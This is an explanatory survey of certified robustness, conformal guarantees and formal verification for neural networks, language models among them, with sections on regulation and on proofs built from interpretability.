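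In this example, the attack moves the photograph farther than the certified radius. If the attacker can move the photograph by at most 0.5, the altered photograph is at most 0.2 inside the "dog" region and can't get a certificate at radius 0.5. A certificate that covers the attacker's full range therefore proves that the network would have given the same answer for the original photograph. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but the user has to know the attacker's limit, and the original answer may have been wrong.

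They also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees a certified radius of 0.3 knows not to search for adversarial examples within that distance. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the network, but this does little if the attacker has a copy of the network and can compute the certificates themselves.

Their claim that certificates create a false sense of security is plausible, but they do not test how users interpret certificates. They call for such research and point to similar studies of privacy guarantees.

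### Rotations, camera angles and weather

Most certificates cover small changes to colour values, but a camera on a vehicle is more likely to tilt than to be attacked with a computed pattern of noise. Rotating a CIFAR-10 photograph by 10 degrees moves points near its corners by almost four pixels. Where a black area meets a white one, some colour values then change by the full 255 steps, far more than a certificate with a radius of 8 steps covers.

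Researchers can certify rotations directly. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe a method from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. It treats each colour value as a function of the angle and encloses it between two straight lines:

1. Compute the rotated photograph at a few sample angles, ten in some tests. For each colour value, find the line that lies as close as possible below all the samples, and another that lies as close as possible above them.
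2. Compute a limit on how fast the gap between the colour value and each line can change with the angle.
3. Check the gap at many evenly spaced angles and move each line outwards far enough to cover everything in between. If the gap changes by at most 0.2 per degree and no angle is more than 0.005 degrees from a checked one, an extra 0.001 is enough.
4. Use linear bound propagation to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image between the lines.

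The program splits the range of angles into short pieces and repeats the procedure for each. This works well because a rotation varies only one number, the angle, whereas an attacker who can alter every colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph can vary 3,072. The table shows the results for rotations in either direction. The networks in the "other" rows were tested on only 100 photographs each, so their figures are less certain.

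| Photographs | Largest rotation | Training | Correct without rotation | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30° | Other | 98% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 30° | For geometric certificates | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10° | Other | 74% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10° | For geometric certificates | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 5° | Other | – | 18% |
| TinyImageNet | 5° | For geometric certificates | 26.0% | 13.0% |

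For the CIFAR-10 network with the 65% figure, the new method took 1.9 seconds per photograph, compared with about 40 minutes for the older method it builds on. Part of the speedup comes from running on a graphics chip. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues also certify robustness to scaling, shearing and shifts. They aim to verify networks that detect runways during landing, but the method so far handles only classification. The next step is to extend it to finding an object's position.

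These proofs cover images that a computer has rotated with a particular formula, which blends neighbouring pixels and leaves the corners black. A tilted camera produces a somewhat different image. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) comes closer to real cameras by verifying changes of viewpoint. Earlier methods based on smoothing needed a three-dimensional model of the scene to do this. A homography relates two views of a flat surface, so it suits a runway or a road sign better than a pedestrian.

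Weather is even harder to certify against, because a verifier needs an exact description of every image it should check, and nobody has one for all the ways snow can look on a road. An engineer could write a simple formula for fog and prove that a network tolerates it, but the proof would cover only the images the formula can produce. For a sticker on a road sign, the closest match is a certificate that allows any change within one patch of the image, but it would not cover a sticker larger than that patch.

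### The same training with a different seed

Another objection concerns the progress that researchers report. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. They did the same with images of the surface of Mars, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a five-minute limit per check.

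The digit networks were almost equally accurate, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, the verifier proved robustness for an average of 54.3% of images, but the standard deviation was 28.9 points. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii tested and 11.8 at the other.

Le and Cao compared these figures with the largest improvement in certified robustness that they found in each of 11 papers, including those on BRONet and LipNeXt. The improvements ranged from 2.0 to 9.9 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are unconvincing because a lucky seed could produce a difference of that size.

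The comparison is weaker than it looks because the study's networks all had ordinary training, while the 11 papers propose methods designed to produce certificates. The spread also depends on the radius. The average certified share for digits fell from 82% at radius 0.006 to 22% at 0.008, so at 0.007 a network that withstands only slightly larger changes than the average network can have a much higher certified share. For the Mars images, the standard deviation could reach about 5 points even if all ten networks were equally robust overall, since each might fail on different images among the 100 tested. The study gives researchers a good reason to train with several seeds and report the spread, but it doesn't show how large the spread is for networks with certified training.

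Each certificate applies to one trained network, so it remains valid even if networks trained from other seeds give different results. A developer could train ten networks and keep the one with the most certificates. To test this approach, Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and compared each network's results on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits, so the best network on one half was also very good on the other. For Mars images it fell as low as 0.31, so a developer who chooses a network this way should measure the share of images it certifies again on fresh images.

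### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Smoothing can certify large networks without costing them much accuracy, but it needs thousands of runs per photograph. The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of these runs with a threshold on a single score:

1. Collect a few hundred typical photographs, which need no labels, and run the full smoothing certificate on each.
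2. Add noise once to each photograph and record the network's score for its answer.
3. Choose a threshold that few photographs without a certificate exceed.
4. For a new photograph, take a vote over 50 noisy copies to get the answer. Approve it if its score on one further noisy copy exceeds the threshold.

An attack within the radius can't change the answer for a photograph that has a full certificate, so only photographs without one can lead to a false approval. Since an attack can also raise the score, the threshold has to be stricter than the target alone would require. To keep false approvals to 5% at a radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.5, at most 1.6% of the calibration photographs may exceed the threshold without a certificate.

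A new photograph then takes 51 runs instead of 2,000. The developer can also use the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an answer, which saves less computation but recovers the lost approvals. The table shows the results for a 50-layer network on ImageNet.

| Radius | Certified by the full method | Approved by the proxy | Average runs if the full method checks rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
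| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 829 |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1,042 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 1,512 |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | None | – |

At 0.75, setting a strict enough threshold would take about 1,200 calibration photographs, and the experiments used 200 to 500. More computation during calibration also helps. With a larger network and 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration photograph, the share approved at radius 0.5 rose from 37.5% to 49.8%, compared with 68.4% for the full method.

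In exchange, the developer gives up the guarantee for each photograph. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, about 6% of approved answers lacked a full certificate, but the share was 12% for cats and deer and 4% for ships. The 5% limit on false approvals is an average over typical photographs, so the false approvals could all come from photographs on which the proxy always fails. An attacker who found these could submit only those. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that attackers do not control which photographs arrive, and they suggest uses such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate. If attackers can choose the photographs, the proxy lacks the main advantage of a certificate.

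### The case for paying

Defenders of certificates point to the history of defences without them, which Cullen and colleagues themselves describe. Adversarial training stopped attacks that take one step along the gradient, so attackers took many steps. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened scores of another, was meant to stop those, but better attacks defeated it too. A certificate ends this cycle for the input changes it covers, because it holds however an attacker searches for them. Attackers can still use other kinds of change, steal the network or corrupt its training data.

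Whether a certificate is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how common attacks are. In the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, certified training at 8/255 lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 78.2% to 55.1% and gave certificates for 35.8%. If a future attack reduced the uncertified network's accuracy on attacked photographs to zero, the certified network would make fewer errors overall only if more than about 39% of all photographs were attacked. If an error under attack were ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold would be about 6%. At 2/255, where certified training lowers accuracy less, the corresponding thresholds are 9% and 1%. At both radii, the uncertified network is more accurate on ordinary photographs and under the attacks known today, but its developer is relying on nobody finding a much better attack.

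The case for a certificate is much stronger when a network has only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning. The collision-avoidance networks described earlier take five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. An engineer can require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. A proof of this requirement covers every such situation, not just small changes around test cases, and the requirement is itself about safety. Nobody had to make these networks less accurate to verify them. The counterexamples were also useful, since each one is a specific situation in which the network violates a requirement.

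Correct advice at one moment can still be followed by a collision. To prove that no collision will occur, a program has to calculate every position the aircraft could reach after following the advice, allowing for errors in the measured distance and speed. It then has to check the network again for all of these positions and continue until the danger has passed. If the controller receives camera images, the program also needs a formula for the image the camera would produce at each position. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) approximates these images by moving and reshaping several objects in the picture separately, whereas an earlier exact method allowed only rotation combined with shifts.

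### What European regulators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers have to state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use. They also have to take measures, "where appropriate", against adversarial examples, corrupted training data and other attacks. The article sets no radius or minimum certified accuracy, and it does not mention mathematical proofs. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage.

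These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. In a legal and technical analysis, Finck and colleagues (2025) identify shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. They hope to inform the standards that will make those provisions specific.

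The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for more detailed evidence in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. The evidence should be proportionate to the risk and show that a system works safely throughout its declared operating conditions. It includes robustness testing and monitoring in use. EASA also says authorities should ask how a developer has verified that a model meets "generalisation and robustness properties", but the paper does not prescribe a verification method.

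Much of this framework is still a proposal. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. In June 2026 it released for comment a third issue of its guidance, which extends to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was still working out how to apply the framework to each area of aviation. A document on EASA's research project on approving machine learning says that more research is needed to find workable ways to show compliance.

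None of the certificates described here would satisfy either set of requirements by itself. A pixel-based certificate could support a developer's claim under Article 15 to have taken measures against adversarial examples, but it would not address corrupted training data or show that the system is accurate. For aviation, certificates for a few hundred test photographs provide little evidence about the rest of the operating conditions. A proof that covers every input in a stated range, as for the collision-avoidance networks, comes closest to what EASA asks for, but a developer would still have to show that the range includes every situation the aircraft can meet and that the proved property is the right one.

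## How far guarantees extend to language models

An engineer can state the range of every input to a collision-avoidance network and list every possible output, but a language model accepts any text and can return any text. Generalization bounds cover language models with up to a billion weights, but they limit only the average loss. It is much harder to guarantee what a model will write in a given case or how its output will change when the prompt changes.

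### Why text is harder

A prediction set for a photograph lists labels, and a program can check every possible label, but it can't check every possible text. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) puts the number of possible sequences of only 20 tokens at about 10⁹⁰. Proofs have the same problem. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every text in the allowed set.

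A language model's answers are also harder to check. A program can test whether a house price falls within an interval, but a long answer may be mostly right, or right only under conditions it leaves out. A person or another model has to judge the calibration answers, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those judgments are.

Text has no natural equivalent of a small change in a pixel's colour. Adding "un" to "safe" reverses its meaning, and a paraphrase can replace every word in a sentence without changing what it means.

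### Removing claims that may be false

Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced conformal factuality in 2024. Their program does not list possible answers. It takes the answer that the model gave and removes the risky parts. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, restate the method with a proof. With 99 calibration prompts and an 80% target, it works as follows:

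1. Have the language model answer all 99 prompts, and split each answer into claims that can be checked separately.
2. Give every claim a risk score, which is higher the less sure the model is of it.
3. Have a judge mark each claim as true or false, and record the lowest risk score among the false claims in each answer. If an answer has no false claims, record infinity.
4. Sort the 99 recorded numbers and take the 20th smallest as the cutoff.
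5. For a new prompt, keep only the claims with a risk score below the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.12 and the model describes the Eiffel Tower:

| Claim | Risk score | True | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stands in Paris | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| It opened in 1889 | 0.08 | Yes | Yes |
| Its frame is wrought iron | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| It is the tallest building in Europe | 0.30 | No | No |
| It is about 330 metres tall | 0.35 | Yes | No |

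The filter removes the false claim along with two true ones. Any cutoff up to 0.30 would have removed the false claim, so 0.30 is the number this answer would contribute as a calibration case. A filtered answer contains no false claims if its number is at least as large as the cutoff. The probability of this is at least 80%, by the same rank argument as for conformal intervals.

The guarantee is that 80% of filtered answers contain no false claims, which is stricter than 80% of claims being true. But an empty answer also contains no false claims, so a program that deletes everything meets any target. Coverage is therefore not very informative unless we also know how much of each answer remains.

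### Cutoffs that depend on the prompt

A single cutoff guarantees only marginal coverage, so it can fail for some kinds of prompt. Rubashevskii and colleagues collected 300 answers in each of eight categories and trained a small network to predict a suitable cutoff for each prompt from a numerical summary of it. They divided the risk scores by this prediction, then used separate answers to calibrate one cutoff for the rescaled scores. The rank argument still applies no matter how poor the predictions are.

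The table shows the share of answers without false claims in four of the categories, for two language models and a target of 80%.

| Category | Mistral 7B, one cutoff | Mistral 7B, adaptive | Gemma 3 12B, one cutoff | Gemma 3 12B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Artworks | 75.5% | 81.1% | 65.1% | 81.2% |
| Landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 79.8% | 79.3% |
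| Events | 78.0% | 81.5% | 74.0% | 77.7% |

Across all eight categories, the adaptive method reduced the average distance from the target from 3.6 to 0.9 percentage points for Mistral and from 6.5 to 0.9 for Gemma. It did not make the answers much longer. Both methods removed about 82% of the correct claims for Mistral and 81% for Gemma, leaving four or five claims per answer.

The filter removes so many correct claims because the risk scores are poor at picking out false ones. On a measure of detection where a perfect risk score would get 1, the best one for Mistral got 0.36 and random guessing got 0.19. The answers were also long, with about 25 claims each, judging by how many the filter removed and kept. If a fifth of the claims are false, a typical answer contains five false ones, and the filter has to remove all five to succeed.

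Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, sample many answers to a prompt, score each with a verifier, and return a set of whole answers that should contain at least one correct answer. The score cutoff depends on features of the prompt and is set using Gibbs and colleagues' method for coverage under many weightings. In simulations with 50 answers per prompt, a single cutoff too often returned sets with no correct answer on hard prompts, while the new method kept the rate of such failures close to its 10% target at every level of difficulty. No cutoff can help if all 50 answers are wrong, and the user still has to work out which answer in the set is correct.

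### Reasoning in steps

A step in a calculation is useful only if the steps it relies on are also there. A 2025 method by Rubin-Toles and others therefore keeps a step only if it also keeps everything that step depends on. The method scores each step by how often it reappears when the model solves the problem again.

Scoring claims by frequency penalizes correct but unusual solutions. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) describes a solution with 12 correct claims that used a less common technique. At a 94% target, the older method removed all 12. The paper's method, which learns to combine frequency with features such as a claim's position and its links to other claims, kept nine.

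One test of the method used 202 competition problems from the MATH collection, which GPT-5-mini had solved in an average of 7.3 claims each. At a 97% target, the learned scores kept 1.76 claims per problem instead of 0.73, with coverage within half a point of the target. At 98% and 99%, the method removed every claim because too few calibration solutions contained errors. Before filtering, 81.2% of the solutions were free of errors. Raising that share to about 97% meant deleting three quarters of the claims, most of them correct. On 710 simpler problems from the FELM collection, the method met its target at nine of ten levels but kept more claims than the older method at only six of those nine.

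Wang, Shi and colleagues apply the cutoff while the model is still reasoning (*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, 2026). After each step, a program computes a risk score for the whole chain so far and stops the model if it exceeds the cutoff. The table shows how often all the kept steps were correct and what share of steps was kept. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, and the last dataset tests general knowledge.

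| Problems | Target | All remaining steps correct | Steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 90% | 90.8% | 34.8% |
| MATH | 95% | 94.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K | 90% | 92.1% | 26.9% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 95.3% | 18.1% |
| General knowledge | 90% | 89.9% | 25.3% |
| General knowledge | 95% | 94.8% | 13.9% |

They can also guarantee that, with 90% probability, the program keeps every correct step, but it then removes only 4% to 10% of the steps.

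The proof requires that the risk score never fall as the chain grows. Wang and colleagues add a penalty for each step to ensure this, but they can't compute how large it must be for every prompt, so they estimate it from calibration data. A simple repair would be to replace the score with the highest score so far, in both calibration and deployment, because that value can't fall.

Stopping early also lets the model revise its answer. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, this corrected 43% of the wrong answers and made 16% of the right ones wrong, compared with 12% and 70% when the filter ran only after the model had finished. But the 43% and 16% apply to groups of different sizes, so a model that starts out right on more than about 73% of problems would still lose more correct answers than it gains.

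### What the judge and the prompts must be like

If the judge accepts false claims, the guarantee covers only errors that the judge detects. Suppose that 80% of filtered answers pass the judge, each with four claims, and that 2% of the accepted claims are false. If these mistakes are independent, about 74% of answers are free of false claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and compared its judgments with those of people on 40 claims. Most disagreements were over correct claims that GPT-4o had rejected, which makes the filter stricter than necessary. But with only 40 claims, the true rate of wrongly accepted claims could be as high as 7% even if GPT-4o had wrongly accepted none.

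New prompts must also be exchangeable with the calibration prompts. In these experiments, both sets came from a random split of one collection, so the condition held by design. It may not hold for a public chatbot, which gets questions on new subjects and from users trying to provoke errors. Each model update also requires newly judged answers for calibration.

Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) showed in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails withstands every prompt, so blocking bad prompts in advance can't fully solve the problem. His result doesn't rule out average guarantees over prompts from a known source, or proofs that cover a stated set of inputs.

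### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

The standard design of language models rules out certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, which would otherwise be the kind of proof that takes the least computation. These models are transformers, which represent each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Their central component, attention, combines information across tokens. It computes a score for every pair of tokens by multiplying their numbers together, turns the scores into weights with the softmax, and returns a weighted average of the tokens.

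Attention can magnify a change in the input without limit, because the input determines both the weights and the values they multiply. Suppose each token is a single number and a text consists of the tokens 0, M and −M. The first token's score with every token is 0, so all three get a weight of one third and the average is 0. If the first token changes from 0 to a tiny positive ε, its scores with the other two become εM and −εM. This shifts weight from −M to M and moves the average to about ⅔M²ε. Attention therefore magnifies the change 67 times if M is 10 and 6,667 times if M is 100.

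Transformers normally rescale each token before attention, which keeps M from growing without limit. But the rescaling divides by the standard deviation of the token's numbers, so it greatly magnifies changes when the standard deviation is close to zero. Programs usually add 0.00001 to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. This limits the magnification to about 316 for one rescaling, but multiplying the limits for ten rescalings gives 10²⁵.

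Brau and colleagues describe several replacements. One computes the scores from the squared distance between tokens, which gives a finite constant that worsens as the text gets longer. LipsFormer instead uses the cosine of the angle between two tokens, which always lies between −1 and 1, and also replaces the rescaling step. In October 2026 Brau and colleagues concluded that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider the replacements better suited to stabilizing training.

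*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that limiting a language model's Lipschitz constant would also make it less capable. To copy a name from an earlier sentence, for example, a model has to put nearly all its attention on one token and switch abruptly when a different token fits better. A small Lipschitz constant forces the attention weights to change gradually.

### What verifiers can prove about transformers

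A verifier can analyze standard attention within a small region, where attention can magnify changes in its input only by a limited amount. Attention is still harder to bound than a ReLU, partly because it multiplies uncertain quantities together. Bounds that treat the attention weights separately also ignore the constraint that the weights sum to one.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights, the first between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. If a verifier treats these ranges separately, the first two weights could both be 0.5, so it cannot prove that the first is always larger. If it also requires the weights to add up to one, it can rule that case out, because the third weight would have to be 0, which is below its minimum. It can then prove that the first weight always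 exceeds the second by at least 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues used bounds of this kind to certify the output of two language models under small changes to the embeddings. The first was BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million weights and classified film reviews as positive or negative. The method certified between 90% and 97% of its cases, depending on the method's settings. The second was the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, for which they certified that the predicted next token stays the same. On a larger GPT-2 with 355 million weights, the method certified 41% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per case, while attacks showed that at most 91% were robust.

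Only the results for the first layer are fully proven. For deeper layers and the final output, the program estimates one error term by sampling and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample in 450 tests, which supports these results but does not prove them. The certified changes are also tiny, between 3% and 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so a certificate does not cover any other sentence.

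Other researchers are improving the bounds themselves. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that proves many cases earlier methods could not, and its advantage grows with network depth.

### Replacing words

A useful certificate for text would have to cover at least some sentences besides the original. Robin Jia and others published certificates against word substitutions in 2019. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes how a verifier can handle synonyms. If ten words in a sentence have five alternatives each, counting the original, there are nearly ten million versions of the sentence. The verifier doesn't check each version separately. For each word, it forms the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of all five alternatives. Together, the ten regions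 cover every version, along with many points between the embeddings that correspond to no word.

The verifier must then propagate these regions through the whole model. Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time because, they report, verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. They build each layer's input region from the values that altered sentences produce there, so the separate proofs cannot be combined into a proof about the whole model.

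The property to be proved is also often false, and a better verifier would not change that. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a dictionary synonym, GPT-2's next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases. Not all of these changes are mistakes, because the synonym may not fit the context, and a different word can call for a different continuation. For language models, an unchanged next token may therefore be the wrong property to prove. Proving that the full answer keeps its meaning would be more useful, but nobody has a formula for sameness of meaning.

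Attackers can also insert or delete words as well as substitute them. This moves every later word to a new position, so the altered sentence falls outside the certified regions. In 2023 Andy Zou and others made language models comply with harmful requests by appending a string of tokens, an insertion that a certificate for synonyms does not cover.

### Proofs about chosen prompts and likely continuations

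Some researchers avoid the problem of distance by specifying the texts they want to cover. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a small mechanism that closes an open quotation mark in a model the size of GPT-2, for a declared set of 1,280 prompts. To make this possible, the researchers removed the model's rescaling steps after training and replaced some attention heads with short programs. The proof therefore applies only to that behaviour in the modified model.

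Another approach is to bound the probability of a bad output. A program can follow the most likely continuations of a prompt and multiply the token probabilities along each one. Suppose the continuations it has followed have a total probability of 97%, including 2% for those that break a rule. The remaining 3% could all obey the rule or all break it, so the true probability of breaking it lies between 2% and 5%. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Stathatos et al., 2026) computes certified intervals of this kind for transformers in engineering tasks.

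Such an interval needs no calibration data, has no sampling error, and holds for the particular prompt even if an attacker wrote it. It is narrow only if a manageable number of continuations accounts for most of the probability, which is plausible for a short code with a fixed format. For an essay of 500 tokens, even if the model gave its most likely token a probability of 90% at every step, the most likely text would have a probability of only about 10⁻²³. A program must also be able to check the rule, so the method can establish how often an output breaks a format but not how often it contains a false claim.

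## Whether a guarantee requires understanding the network

Conformal prediction uses a network's errors, randomized smoothing uses its outputs on noisy copies of an input, and a verifier works through its weights mechanically. None of these methods requires knowing why the network gives its answers. Supporters of calibration consider this their main advantage, because the same procedure works for a linear formula, a language model or a future architecture.

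Others argue that such guarantees will stay limited to averages and small changes to the input. Suppose every wolf in the training and calibration photographs stands in snow, and the classifier has learned to detect snow. It makes few errors on these photographs and its prediction sets are valid, but it will call a wolf on grass a dog. An analysis of what the network computes could reveal this problem, while more photographs from the same source would not.

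Such an analysis can't replace knowledge of the world. It would not reveal a coming change in house prices or get around the impossibility theorems for individual patients. Understanding a network can support guarantees about what it will do, but whether its answers are right also depends on the cases it is given.

### A theory of training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory of how networks learn is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, after branches of physics such as statistical mechanics. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information, because researchers can record every weight and gradient during training. Physicists who study many interacting particles predict summary quantities instead of each particle's path, and Simon and colleagues expect the same approach to work for networks.

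Their evidence includes simplified models with exact solutions, limits such as infinite width (the source of the neural tangent kernel), and patterns that recur across different networks. It also includes simple empirical laws, such as the edge of stability, which concerns the curvature of the loss. If the loss has curvature h in some direction, a training step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks if h is below 2/η and grows if h is above it. In many networks, the largest curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays close to that value. With a step size of 0.01, it would settle near 200 regardless of what the network is learning.

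Scaling laws are another example. They describe how the loss falls as networks and datasets grow, so developers can use small training runs to predict the loss of a large one. A related theory shows how to transfer settings such as the step size from small networks to large ones.

Critics accept that some theory will emerge but doubt that it will be broad or useful. Most of this research explains what experimenters had already observed. Its main practical success is a set of rules for transferring training settings, which engineers could have found by experiment or from much simpler models. For guarantees, the most important criticism is that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit that network.

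The role of the data is also unresolved. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels implies that a theory must account for the structure of the data to explain why networks work on new cases. Simon and colleagues include the data in their framework, but acknowledge that no one has yet found a simple description of real data.

### Could the predictions become bounds?

Simon and colleagues say that this research favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. To turn a prediction into a bound, a theorist has to prove how far the true value can deviate from it. Suppose someone proved that networks trained with different random seeds have an average error rate of 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. By Chebyshev's inequality, a developer could then conclude, before training and without a test set, that at most 1% of training runs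 would produce a network with an error rate above 7%.

Empirical laws do not provide such a proof, because they only summarize networks that researchers have already measured. Even a proven law would describe only averages. A failure that occurs once in a billion cases changes the error rate by 0.0000001 percentage points, far less than any scaling law can resolve. Two networks with the same predicted loss can therefore have completely different rare failures.

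The US defence research agency DARPA is funding work on a broader kind of guarantee through its AI Quantified programme, announced in 2024. The programme is meant to test whether mathematics, together with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do. It considers single problems, classes of problems and still broader "natural" classes. A test set is enough to assess average performance on one fixed collection of problems, but a guarantee for a class is harder. For example, correct answers on sums of three-digit numbers do not show that a network can add thirty-digit numbers. Guaranteeing both would require showing that the network uses a method of addition that works at any length.

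### Proofs that use the mechanism

In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, a program can compute the exact accuracy by running the network on all 16.8 million lists. This is a valid proof and requires no understanding of the network, but each additional number in the list multiplies the number of possible lists by 64.

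A shorter proof uses how these networks work. Attention gives most of the weight to the largest number, and the network's other parameters copy that number to the output. A proof can therefore fix the largest number and the last number in the list, then show that filling the other places with a single repeated number is the worst case. This leaves about 64³, or 262,000, combinations, not counting differences in how often each number occurs. The result is less exact because the worst list in each group sets the bound for the whole group.

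Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more accurate accounts of its mechanism gave tighter bounds. This supports the view that understanding a network measurably helps in proving guarantees about it, though only for networks that are tiny by current standards.

The main obstacle they found was the part of the weights that fits no explanation. Suppose the described mechanism leaves 1,000 errors of size 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, a total of 10. Over several layers, these allowances can make the bound useless, even if the explanation is nearly complete.

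### Circuits with proven faithfulness

Researchers who study how networks work internally often look for a circuit, a small set of components responsible for some behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they fix all the other components at constant values, such as zero, and check whether the output stays nearly the same. They usually test only a sample of inputs, so a circuit that passes may still stop matching the network when an input changes slightly.

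Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. Their program joins the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then uses α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every input in a region. Starting from the full network, it removes one component at a time and keeps each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

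The table compares these circuits with those the same search found when it checked only sampled inputs. A circuit counts as faithful if it stays within the tolerance throughout the region. The proven circuits are all faithful by construction.

| Images | Faithful circuits, sampling | Components, sampling | Components, proven | Time, sampling | Time, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
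| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

In every group, more than half of the sampled circuits failed, although the proven ones needed at most about three more components on average. The choice of constant values for the removed components caused similar problems. When Hadad and colleagues let those values vary over everything the network could produce in a region, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with fixed values remained faithful.

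A faithful circuit can also contain unnecessary parts. Suppose one component outputs x₂, two others each output x₁, and the network combines all three with "exclusive or". The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing any one component changes the result, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids such unnecessary parts if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and they give conditions under which this holds.

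These proofs make an explanation more trustworthy without making the network easier to verify. The verifier has to analyze the whole network plus a copy of the circuit, so the method only works on networks that verifiers can already handle. Achieving the saving that Gross and colleagues looked for on a larger network would require showing that a circuit is faithful without this analysis.

### Estimating rare failures without a proof

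The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic behaviour by AI systems, no longer requires proof. It wants to use the structure of a network's computation to estimate how often the network will fail. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a failure that occurs only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one failure by testing would take about 10¹⁸ cases, but a few hundred million are enough to estimate each condition's probability separately to within about 10%.

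The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof would have to rule this out, whereas ARC's method assumes independence until someone points out a reason to doubt it. This assumption avoids the problem of leftover errors in compact proofs, because 1,000 unexplained errors should mostly cancel if they are unrelated.

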